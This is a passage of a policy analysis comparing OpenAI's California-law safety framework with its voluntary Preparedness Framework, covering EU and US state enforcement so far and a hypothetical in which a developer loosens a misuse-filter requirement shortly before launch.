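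Under the legal document, OpenAI must test its models against performance levels that it has "pre-determined" as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. California can penalise a developer for not following its own framework, so OpenAI would take a legal risk if it chose a level after seeing the score. However, the document does not list the levels. The final determination is also a "holistic judgment", so, as under the Preparedness Framework, a model can exceed a level without being judged to have reached the threshold.

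Other promises appear only in the voluntary document. The highest cyber tier in the legal framework has almost the same definition as the Critical threshold, but it doesn't carry the promise to halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards. OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It also says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts.

Separating the two documents makes the voluntary promises harder, but not necessarily impossible, to enforce. California law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The Preparedness Framework fits that description, so the attorney general could argue that OpenAI must comply with both documents. OpenAI could reply that the law requires one framework and that it has clearly identified which one. No court is publicly known to have decided the question.

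The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk is a surer route because it applies beyond the legal framework. If OpenAI broke the halt rule but told the public it had followed it, the state could sue over the statement. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, which would probably protect a company that had sincerely adopted a defensible reading of an ambiguous rule.

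Keeping two documents may let a company publish ambitious goals with less risk of a fine for missing them, but readers now have to check which document a promise is in before relying on it.

The EU Code may also require OpenAI to revise the legal document. Signatories that use risk tiers must define at least one tier that their model has not reached. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical cyber threshold in September, so OpenAI must add a higher cyber tier unless it has done so since May or relies on a different kind of criterion.

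### Enforcement so far

No developer was publicly known to have paid a penalty under any of these rules by early December 2026. California's attorney general had neither confirmed nor denied an investigation into The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

The EU's AI Office held technical discussions with developers during the first year but could not compel them to cooperate. It can now demand documents, including model reports, obtain access to a model for testing, and order a company to reduce a risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as escalating. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers to a document request can be fined. The office could use such a request to get dated test logs and policy drafts, which could establish whether the tests or the policy changes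 came first without a lawsuit.

State officials' most visible action was over the Hugging Face breach. In a letter dated 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 counterparts told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned of court sanctions if it did not. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks until it could show it ran them responsibly. California, New York and Illinois did not sign. The letter refers to consumer-protection and data-privacy laws but not to any law on frontier AI.

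The attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep all records relating to the unreleased model involved in the breach. Those should include any record of whether staff considered the model Critical, which OpenAI has never said publicly. But preserving records does not give anyone the right to read them, and the public will see them only if a lawsuit or a later request leads to their release. The demand to stop the tests could also have made thresholds harder to apply, since a developer needs such tests to tell whether a model is Critical. California filed its own lawsuit over the breach in November.

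### A requirement loosened a week before launch

Suppose all four sets of rules are in force, unchanged, in 2028. A large developer's published framework requires its misuse filter to block 99% of dangerous questions. The filter blocks 93%, so the company lowers the requirement to 90% and launches the model a week later.

| Date in 2028 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company learns that the filter blocks 93%. |
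| 8 March | It lowers the requirement from 99% to 90%. |
| 15 March | It launches the model and publishes the report that the states require. The AI Office must have the new framework by the end of the day. |
| 5 April | The AI Office must have the full model report, if the company delayed it. |
| 7 April | The company must have published the new framework and its justification under the state laws. |
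| No fixed date | The company publishes the Illinois audit within 30 days of receiving it. |

In California, the public might not see the looser rule until 23 days after the launch. The company would probably publish it sooner, because claiming to comply with its framework while its website still showed 99% could be misleading. Readers could then compare the old and new texts and read the official reason for the change, but they would not necessarily learn that the company already had the 93% result when it changed the rule. If the company falsely claimed that the result had not influenced the change, the attorney general could sue. The law protects staff who assess the relevant risks if they report a violation to the attorney general.

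Under New York's RAISE Act, a developer would disclose the same information on the same dates, unless the state's new office had asked for more. The act does not protect whistleblowers, so an employee in New York would have to rely on other laws for protection.

The Illinois auditor could see from the test record of 1 March and the amendment of 8 March that the test came first. But the auditor's job is to check compliance, and a company that properly amended its rule before launch may have complied throughout. The law does not require the auditor to report that the amendment followed a bad result.

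The AI Office would know about the change by launch day and could ask for the test logs. It could also order the company to improve the filter if it found the remaining risk unacceptable. The public might not learn any of this, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

The 30-day rule adds little when a company is already open about its changes. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic published its looser security standard before it launched Claude Opus 4, far sooner than any of the states would require. An Illinois-style audit would have been more useful, because the auditor could have checked whether Anthropic met the old standard until the amendment, and would have had to report any material breach.
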